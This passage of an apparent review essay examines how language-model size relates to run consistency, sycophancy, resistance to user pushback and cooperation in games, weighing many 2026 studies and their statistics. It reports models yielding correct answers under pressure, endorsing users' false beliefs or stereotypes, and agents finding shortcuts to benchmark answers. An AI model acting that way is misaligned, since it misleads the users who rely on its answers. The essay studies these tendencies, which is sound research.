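They first describe each run by twelve features, such as its number of steps and the shares of steps that edit files or produce errors. A classifier learns to predict from these features whether a run fixed the fault. A method called SHAP then splits each prediction into twelve contributions, which show how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted odds of success relative to the average run. If **a** and **b** are the lists of contributions for two runs, their similarity is

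S = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

An agent's score is the average of S over all pairs of its runs. Suppose there were only two features, length and errors. If their contributions were 0.4 and 0.2 in one run and 0.2 and 0.1 in another, S would be 1 because the proportions are the same. A third run with contributions of −0.4 and −0.2 would have a similarity of −1 to both. The metric compares general features of the runs, such as length and errors, and doesn't measure whether the agent edited the right code.

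The score *across tasks* uses all of an agent's runs. The score *within tasks* compares only repeated attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks with at least three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Consistency across tasks | Consistency within tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 (0.272 to 0.364) |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 (0.238 to 0.374) |
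| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 (0.291 to 0.405) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | too few repeated tasks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 (0.457 to 0.666) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 (0.720 to 0.879) |

The largest Llama model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest and solved far more tasks, yet its consistency was almost the same. The three Llama agents belong to one family and ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, with 1,191 to 2,000 runs each, so they provide better evidence than Jeong's ten models that consistency doesn't depend on size.

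The scores within tasks are more informative than the scores across tasks. With thousands of runs, the average similarity cannot fall noticeably below zero, because the runs cannot all point in opposite directions. The Llama scores across tasks are close to this minimum, which could hide differences between the models. The scores within tasks are well above it and are still nearly equal.

Llama 405B scored 0.03 higher than Llama 8B within tasks, and the published intervals imply a 95% range of about −0.04 to 0.10 for the difference. An advantage much greater than 0.10 for the larger model is therefore unlikely on this measure. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.46 higher than Llama 405B. The range accounts for chance in which tasks the researchers sampled but not for differences between model families, so another family could still show a trend with size.

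The three averages also cover different sets of tasks, with 261 repeated tasks for the smallest model and 100 for the largest. When Banerjee and Raichura divided the tasks by difficulty, the models' scores differed more. On the easiest third, the scores from smallest to largest model were 0.045, 0.213 and 0.085. On the hardest third, made up of tasks that no recorded run solved, they were 0.177, 0.066 and 0.293. Without published intervals, it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with model size, but they suggest that the models behave less alike than their overall averages imply.

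### The gap between open and closed models

The closed models score from 0.77 to 0.83 across tasks, roughly ten times as high as the Llama agents. Banerjee and Raichura caution that this gap may come partly from the harness, because all the open models ran in SWE-agent. A harness can affect several of the twelve features directly, for example by limiting the number of steps or adding text to each message.

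The classifier could make such differences look like consistency. It was trained on runs from all six agents together, and the Claude agents succeeded most often. If Claude runs have a distinctive message length for any reason, the classifier may associate that length with success. Message length would then contribute similarly to the classifier's prediction for every Claude run, even if the agent's approach varied widely. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge this possibility but did not test for it.

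The closed models' lead depends on the classifier. In one of the paper's own checks, which compared the twelve features directly on a common scale, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the closed models no longer scored higher. The classifier is only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.69. It ranks a random successful run above a random failed one 69% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The Llama comparison depends on the same classifier. The range of scores in the direct comparison is wide enough to contain a trend with size, but the paper does not give the Llama scores separately.

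Harnesses can have large effects on performance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on the same questions. Changing the harness moved a single model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. This result concerns accuracy, but an agent that solves many more tasks in one harness than in another probably also takes different actions.

The gap does not seem to come from the harness alone. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same simple harness and had each attempt 50 software repairs five times. The variation in the number of steps, as a percentage of the average, was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

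The order was the same on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions and Llama used 4.2. In a smaller test with five runs at temperature 0, Llama still used 2.3 sequences, while the other three models used between 1.0 and 1.4. Random sampling therefore does not fully explain Llama's inconsistency. Its size could be a cause, but so could its training, since each of the four models comes from a different developer.

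Even when models share a harness, sampling settings can distort the comparison between them. Gemini at first produced identical actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. Mehta found that the service fully applied the temperature setting only when the request also specified a second sampling setting. Without this fix, Gemini would have appeared to be by far the most consistent model.

### When certain failure counts as consistency

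An agent can also be consistent because it always fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, using files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 airline tasks after excluding those with known errors. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

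Their measure of *outcome consistency* records whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average over tasks. A task scores (1 − 1)² = 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent always fails, the task scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the same as if it always succeeds.

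This is a sensible way to measure repeatability, but it makes scores hard to compare between agents of different ability. If an agent's overall accuracy on the benchmark is A, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². An agent with 50% accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, but the minimum rises towards 1 as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The next table shows this minimum alongside τ-bench results from Princeton's website for the study, taken from the pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

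| Model | Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Actual outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.35 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.04 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.35 | 0.829 |

GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but only slightly more consistent. Haiku was consistent mostly because it kept failing the same tasks, so the similar consistency scores don't make the two agents equally dependable.

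Running each task only five times also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because some tasks will have four or five matching results by chance. Rabanser and colleagues intended the measure to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what would happen over many more. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, their preprint used a different formula, which gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all succeed or all fail, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

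A fault in the harness can produce the same kind of consistency. The researchers discovered that their GAIA harness lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. Each of those tasks would have received a perfect consistency score, whatever the model. Before the final version of the study, they fixed this and also blocked several ways for agents to find the correct answers.

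In Mehta's HotpotQA results, models often behaved consistently on hard questions and still answered wrongly. Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten runs used no more than two different sequences of actions. On the 36 hardest questions, the four models were consistent in 61 cases, and in 52 of those their most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 errors, or about 60% of the consistent cases.

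The high rate is partly due to Mehta's definition of a hard question as one on which the models averaged less than 40% correct. Over all 200 questions, models were right more often when they behaved consistently. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, against 41% to 65% where they used four or more. But on the hard questions, where a user would most want a warning, consistency was little assurance of a correct answer. Claude, the most consistent model, was also the most likely to be consistent when wrong. It behaved consistently on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama.

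### Smaller and larger models from one company

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models often match or exceed larger ones in consistency, even though larger models tend to be better calibrated and cope better with changes to their instructions or tools. They suggest, but did not test, that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a task.

Princeton's *Provider* page for Google covers both Flash, which Google sells as its faster, cheaper line, and Pro, which it sells as its more powerful one. The table compares their outcome consistency with their consistency in the order of actions, which is measured in the same way as Yagubyan's tool sequences.

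| Benchmark and models | Outcome, Flash | Outcome, Pro | Order of actions, Flash | Order of actions, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

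Flash's outcomes were at least as consistent as Pro's every time, but Pro's order of actions was at least as consistent as Flash's. If larger models varied more because they could solve a task in more ways, we would expect Pro's order of actions to vary more than Flash's, and it did not. The differences in outcome are also small. With 26 tasks, a gap of 0.07 can arise if one model has a single run that differs from the rest on each of three tasks where the other model's runs all agree.

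Consistency can depend more on the benchmark than on the model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's overall consistency, which also covers actions and use of resources, as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The differences between Flash and Pro in the table are all much smaller.

Newer models have improved much more in accuracy than in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability as the average of consistency, robustness to changes, and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In a typical case, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by only 0.03.

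The researchers compared product lines and release dates, not parameter counts, so these trends may not be effects of size. A blog post about the study, *New Paper*, treats them as effects of size when it warns that scaling up can hurt consistency. But nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-5.5 is larger than GPT-5.2, or how much smaller Flash is than Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so improvements in training may have offset any disadvantage of being smaller.

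Even similar scores are hard to interpret without parameter counts. Equal consistency in Flash and Pro would be some evidence that size matters little if one model had twenty times as many parameters as the other, but it would be no evidence if they were nearly the same size.

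## Social behaviour and yielding to pressure at different model sizes

Model size affects some social behaviours, although agreeing with users, holding a position when they object, cooperating with other agents and showing warmth all look more like dispositions than abilities. Larger instruction-tuned models give up correct answers less often when users object, mainly because they favour those answers more strongly to begin with. The evidence on opinions is thinner, and the results depend heavily on the test. In games of cooperation, training seems to matter at least as much as size, although most of the models tested come from companies that don't disclose model sizes.

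### Agreement with users' opinions

The first well-known result on size came in 2022, when Perez and colleagues gave models questions from users who had described themselves in the first person. Larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred, according to the review of earlier work in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

The later paper *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two behaviours that this result can conflate. In *opinion sycophancy*, a model drops a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. In *factual sycophancy*, it first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. The distinction matters because a user may want agreement on matters of taste, but agreeing with a falsehood is clearly a failure.

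Few studies have tested how readily models of different sizes yield on matters of opinion. Jeong's flip rates showed no visible trend with size among small models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave characters to 13 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much an agreeable character increased its sycophancy. But the smallest model was sycophantic every time even without a character, so an agreeable character could not raise its score.

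### Yielding on facts

The most detailed evidence on yielding over factual questions comes from *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026). They tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered one true and one false answer. They kept the questions on which a model preferred the true answer, then added a message endorsing the false one. On average, models switched to the false answer 17% of the time if the user was very unsure, 47% if the user was very sure and 55% if the message cited an expert. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, had almost no effect.

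A model switches when the push towards the false answer is greater than its original preference for the true one. De Marez and colleagues call this preference the truth margin:

S₀ = log P(true) − log P(false)

Suppose a message lowers the margin by 2. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 90% starts with a margin of 2.20, ends at 0.20 and keeps its answer. A model that gave it 80% starts at 1.39, ends at −0.61 and switches. The pressure affected both models equally, and the second switched only because it was less confident to begin with.

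How often a model switches its answer therefore depends on both its knowledge and its susceptibility to pressure. Between the smallest and largest tuned models in a family, the truth margin rose by a median of 7.68, while the push shrank by only 1.44. Most of the larger models' extra resistance to switching therefore came from a stronger preference for the truth. The drop in the push is still evidence that larger models are less susceptible to pressure, especially since more confident models tend to move further on this scale.

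Larger tuned models switched less often than smaller ones at every level of initial confidence (rank correlations of −0.70 or stronger), but base models showed no such trend. Instruction tuning made models firmer in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Size and its interaction with tuning together accounted for a little over a third of the variation between models in worst-case switching rates.

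Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar trend when they tested 14 tuned models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, on 42,000 factual questions. Larger models abandoned right answers less often when the user endorsed a wrong one. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, almost exactly the range of Jeong's sample. Jeong's stance test showed no trend, but it concerns opinions, so the two results do not conflict.

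When a model was wrong and the user suggested another wrong answer, larger models were no better than smaller ones at finding the right answer. Every model was less accurate when users endorsed wrong answers than when they offered no opinion.

Seo and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depended on the way users phrased their opinions, for example "we think" instead of "I think". Qwen models followed users' opinions most, at a high rate that varied comparatively little with phrasing. Phrasing had more effect on Mistral and Llama 3 models, which followed users' opinions less overall.

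*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that sycophancy decreased with size among small models that score images, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size. However, the reported p value implies only six models, and the task differs greatly from ordinary conversation. Earlier results for text models are less uniform. De Marez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which explanations influenced larger Llama 2 chat models more easily than smaller ones. This may be because larger models are better at following arguments, including bad ones.

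The test format may also matter, since Seo and colleagues asked for a word or phrase without reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models cannot finish reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting a mistake behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have room to reason, the two become distinct, and correction becomes the larger effect. Trends with model size in short answers may therefore not hold for full replies.

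Scoring can blur the same distinction. In the SycEval test, a challenger disputes a model's answer. *FIGS* notes that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

### Pushback over several turns

Hong and colleagues tested tuned models of different sizes in five-turn conversations. Besides the debates described earlier, they used questions that assumed a stereotype and questions with a false premise. The table gives the average number of turns before a model failed to maintain the expected position, the number of reversals per debate, and the result when a prompt told the model to argue as a third person called Andrew.

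| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises | Reversals per debate | Debate as "Andrew" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 2.63 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 | 1.03 | 4.54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 | 0.02 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 | 0.08 | 4.82 |

Larger models resisted pressure for longer in every scenario, but the gains were large only in debates. In the debates, the researchers had told the model which position to keep, so some of the improvement may come from following instructions better, as with formal compliance among Jeong's models. Even the largest Qwen model soon stopped challenging stereotypes when it had no such instruction.

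The smallest Qwen model changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate, out of a possible four, so it often switched back after giving in. The largest almost never changed sides because it rarely gave way.

The prompt about Andrew greatly reduced the effect of size. The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models shrank from 4.07 turns to 0.91, and the gap between the Llama models from 2.41 to 0.26. The smaller models could hold a position for most of a debate but usually did not under the default prompt, which is hard to explain by inability alone. Any estimate of how firmness depends on size is therefore specific to the prompt used.

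Five turns may be too few to reveal how models behave under persistent pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each turn. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth. The published rates include questions where the model did not state the correct fact at the start. The next table excludes those questions from the results on facts, to separate yielding from ignorance.

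| Model | Did not state the fact at first | Collapsed on a fact within 5 turns | Collapsed on a fact within 25 turns | Collapsed on a stereotype within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 32% | 84% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 37% | 32% | 81% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 46% | 91% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 40% | 73% | 21% |
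| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 23% | 64% | 20% |

In the published results, each of the two Olmo models had a collapse rate of 57% after five turns, higher than any of the four commercial models. When the results were corrected for facts the models did not know, both Olmo models were firmer than three of the commercial models. This is not a fair test of size, because the Olmo models saw only the last ten turns and may have known only the easier facts. But it shows how much differences in knowledge can distort a comparison of small and large models.

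The Olmo models also show that training can change how often models of the same size yield to pressure. The Think version, which was trained to reason before answering, yielded on 62% of stereotypes, compared with 44% for the Instruct version. On facts, the two versions yielded at almost the same rate.

Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave way and they could read its reasoning. The correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of these cases, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of these collapses.

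### Cooperation with other agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The pair earns the most when both cooperate, but each player can gain by defecting.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play this and 37 other games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation than size does, but most of the models are closed, so any comparison with size is rough.

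Within a developer's range, larger models generally cooperated more. Claude's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger Sonnet and Opus models 69% to 72%. But Sonnet and Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other language models. The gap between Haiku and Opus may partly reflect this difference, because how often a model cooperates depends heavily on its opponent. Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected.

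Some of OpenAI's smaller models offer a better comparison because they all played under the same design. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%. In the next generation, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The larger model cooperated more in both generations, but the change between generations was at least as striking. Across three generations of Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. The most likely cause is changes in training, although the Mini models may also have changed in size.

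Models also differed in how they ended a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games in each of the first nine rounds. It never cooperated in the tenth and last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round.

Training a model to reason may reduce cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while the reasoning model o1 cooperated 16% of the time. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, the rates were 96% and 20%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that o1 models struggled to cooperate over repeated rounds, while some models without such training cooperated well.

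Some newer reasoning models do cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded mainly to a partner's reputation and actual behaviour. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is always the best choice for both players, the newer models almost always cooperated, while older models without reasoning did so less consistently. Some of the older models' defections may therefore have come from misunderstanding the game. The two groups also differ in size and in other aspects of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

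Cooperation can even depend on the units used for the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate in English varied by 0.855 across these versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest variation for any combination of model and language was 0.080. A model's average cooperation in one version can therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

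There appears to be no published comparison of several sizes of one open-weight family in such games or in shared-resource games. In GovSim, groups of models share a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups fail to preserve it, but this does not show whether larger models in one family would do better.

### Personality and polarisation in simulated societies

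*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated a social experiment on several sizes of open-weight model, but measured polarisation instead of cooperation. It simulated social networks of 100 agents with assigned personalities. The agents posted, replied and followed one another for 30 rounds, and privately reported their opinions on political topics. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Bin Tareaf repeated one central experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

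Each model first completed a questionnaire to test whether it expressed the personalities it had been assigned. The two smallest models failed. Qwen2.5 3B did not rank characters reliably by agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.48 against a required 0.60. Llama 3.2 3B ranked them well, but between the lowest and highest assigned levels, its scores on a five-point scale rose by only 0.35 for openness and 0.71 for agreeableness, less than the required one point. Bin Tareaf added the one-point requirement after seeing this case, and discloses that it excluded a model that would have seemed to contradict the main finding.

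The exclusion is defensible, because personality also had little effect on opinions in the Llama 3.2 societies. But the remaining models all have at least 7 billion parameters. The ability to play a distinct character may depend on size, and a study that excludes models that lack this ability cannot measure that effect.

The main finding is that the effect of openness on the variance of opinions depended on agreeableness. With the original model, raising openness increased the variance from 0.53 to 1.38 in societies of disagreeable agents but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in societies of agreeable agents. This interaction appeared in the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters but not in Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence from the original model is fragile, because when Bin Tareaf left out one of the nine combinations of openness and agreeableness at a time, the interaction stayed significant in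 only three of nine analyses. It stayed significant in all nine for the 14-billion-parameter model and in seven for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Bin Tareaf did not run the single-trait experiments on the largest admitted model, so no single-trait effect can be shown to hold in every admitted model. In the other two Qwen models, the effects went in the same direction as in the original about as often as chance would predict. Raising agreeableness reduced the share of replies between opposing sides in all three models tested, by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.04, but with forty effects to compare, a few such matches would be expected by chance.

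Bin Tareaf reports no systematic relation with size, partly because the overall effect of personality on opinion variance did not change steadily from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But among the three admitted Qwen models, the range of average opinion variance across personality combinations fell steadily, from 2.06 at 7 billion parameters to 1.28 at 14 billion and 0.45 at 32 billion. Only the Llama model, at 0.94, breaks the sequence. Three models would show a steady rise or fall by chance one time in three, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but the data do not establish that size has no effect.

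### Warmth and the idea of a common social trait

Evidence about unprompted warmth is weaker than evidence about yielding or cooperation. The pushback and game studies above do not measure it, and Jeong's Sociality score partly rewards repeating words from the prompt. Larger models describe themselves as more agreeable in questionnaires, but these self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly.

Ward and colleagues studied a related trait, the intention to be helpful. A model passed if it chose a helpful action, then switched to another helpful one on learning that the first was unnecessary. For example, it might suggest a painkiller for a headache, then rest when told the user had already taken one. Scores rose with size within each model family. But the task requires reasoning about changed circumstances, and a model can pass it without any warmth.

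Some social behaviours in games vary together across models. Affonso's measures of trust followed a similar pattern to cooperation, with GPT-5 Nano lowest on both and Claude models highest. But more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. After 25 turns of conversation in Tang and colleagues' tests, the four commercial models ranked in the same order for firmness on facts and on stereotypes, which hints that the same tendency to hold or abandon positions affects both.

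Links between these groups of behaviours are much harder to find. In the four models for which Jeong had both scores, warmth towards users did not predict cooperation in a game. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained to be prosocial or antisocial with their original versions. The antisocial models scored lower on trust in questionnaires, but both trained groups sent more money than the originals in trust games without a record of the other player's behaviour.

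Agreement with users may have several causes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also adopt false claims attributed to other sources. When a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. Some of what looks like deference to users is therefore a general tendency to believe what the prompt asserts. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used a model's internal activity to distinguish three proposed modes of sycophancy perfectly, while a classifier that saw only the text was 57.8% accurate.

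This evidence gives little support to the idea of a single "sociality" trait covering warmth, agreement and cooperation. Testing for one would require measuring all three in the same large set of models, ideally with several sizes from each family. Without such a test, a single score could hide opposite effects of size, for example if larger models cooperated more with other agents but yielded less to users.

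## What studies of small models can and cannot establish

Studies of small models can support several useful conclusions about how language models behave, but they cannot show that size has no effect. Showing that would require a much wider range of sizes and far more models than the nine in Jeong's main analysis. Studies of small models also cannot show on their own how large models behave. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of larger ones, but the best-documented successes concern accuracy, in models of at most about one billion parameters.

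### Conclusions that small models can support

A study of small models can refute a universal claim, because one good counterexample is enough. The Qwen3 models' answers to reworded mathematics problems refute the claim that consistency never depends on size, and the versions with up to 4 billion parameters would have been enough to refute it. This result does not show how many other model families behave the same way.

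Small models are also useful for testing a measure cheaply before running it on large ones. The choice of test models still matters, as Jeong's pilot study shows. Its four models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters and scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on formal compliance. Jeong concluded that the test could not distinguish between models and made the test of opinions the main measure of Compliance. The full sample added models with 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters, which scored only 0.68 and 0.74. The pilot models were too similar in size to show that scores might depend on it.

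Researchers can also isolate the effect of training by comparing two models of the same size, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The comparison is harder to interpret if training changes more than the behaviour of interest. Of the specially trained versions of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues tested, the two that contradicted themselves most also scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower than the original on GSM8K. Lost ability may therefore explain part of their inconsistency, but not all the results, because other versions contradicted themselves without losing any ability. A training effect found in small models may also be absent in larger ones, as the effect of instruction tuning was in Hong and colleagues' debates.

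With open weights, researchers can look for the mechanism behind a behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It used simple classifiers, called probes, to recover information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' internal activity. Probes recovered more from larger models, but the internal activity developed similarly during training at every size. This result is only a hypothesis about a larger model until researchers look for the same pattern there, which they can do if the model's weights and training checkpoints are public.

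### How little nine models can rule out

A correlation from a few models is a rough estimate. To calculate its uncertainty, statisticians usually convert the correlation r to a scale on which the uncertainty is about the same everywhere:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n models, the standard error of Fisher's z is about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.408 for nine models. If the observed correlation is zero, the 95% interval for z is ±1.96 × 0.408, or ±0.80, which corresponds to correlations from −0.66 to 0.66. For Jeong's published Reactivity scores, whose correlation with size was −0.06, the interval runs from −0.70 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction.

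Nine models would also miss most relations of moderate strength. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of nine models would find a significant result only about 12% of the time. Even with a true correlation of 0.6, the chance would be about 40%. The number of models that gives an 80% chance is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of exceeding that threshold to 80%. For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.310 and n is 85.

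*SycoPhantasy* reports a large correlation that did not reach significance. Alongside sycophancy, the study measured how poorly a model's scores matched the evidence in an image. This mismatch had a correlation of −0.74 with model size (p = 0.09), but with only six models, the 95% interval runs from −0.97 to 0.18. The best estimate is still a strong relation, so the lack of significance does not show that size is irrelevant.

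An equivalence test places the burden of proof on the claim of independence. The researcher first chooses the largest correlation that would be too small to matter, for example 0.2. The test supports independence only if the 90% interval for the correlation lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) If the true correlation is zero, the number of models that gives an 80% chance of success is

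n = [(1.645 + 1.28) / z]² + 3

For a limit of 0.2, this gives 212 models. With fewer than 69, the interval would be too wide for the test to succeed even if the observed correlation were zero. The table compares the number of models each kind of test requires.

| Size of correlation | Models for an 80% chance of detecting it | Models for an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger, if the truth is zero |
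|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 212 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 32 |

These figures assume the models are unrelated. Related models provide some of the same information, so a sample that includes them must be larger. Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise, but it cannot make up for having too few models.

### How a narrow range of sizes hides a trend

A correlation also depends on how widely the sizes in a sample vary. Suppose that a behaviour changes steadily with the logarithm of size, and that the correlation is 0.6 across a wide range of models. A second study covers a narrower range, in which the standard deviation of log size is only a fraction u of the original. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the second study should find a correlation of

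r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.35,

r′ = 0.21 / √(0.64 + 0.044) = 0.25

The behaviour depends on size exactly as before, but the correlation has fallen by more than half, so an 80% chance of detecting it now requires about 120 models instead of 20.

The range of model sizes in Jeong's sample is nearly as narrow as in this example. The standard deviation of log₁₀ size is 0.24 among the nine tuned models, compared with 0.63 among the six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At this ratio of 0.38, a correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.28. Jeong found no correlation between formal and stance compliance, and notes that the narrow range of formal compliance scores may have suppressed one. But Jeong does not consider that the narrow range of model sizes could have done the same to correlations with size.

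Other researchers have seen a narrow range hide a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two sets of models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by plotting accuracy against validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. In one set, accuracy showed no trend as loss fell. The trend was clearer in the other set, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend to the first set's narrow range.

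The formula assumes a linear relation, so it cannot correct for one that changes direction outside the sample. The effect of conversation history in Tosato and colleagues' study reversed at about 50 billion parameters, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy in Lunardi and colleagues' tests changed sign at about 15 billion. A study of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters would have missed both changes, however precise its measurements.

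### What else changes with the parameter count

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways that could affect their behaviour. For example, differences in training data and model generation complicate Jeong's comparison of Gemma 2 with Gemma 3.

Training settings can also affect results, especially for very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers train models of several sizes without careful tuning, the smallest may perform badly because of their settings, and the difference will look like an effect of size. The models in this study are far smaller than Jeong's, so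 the finding does not show that poor tuning affected Jeong's sample.

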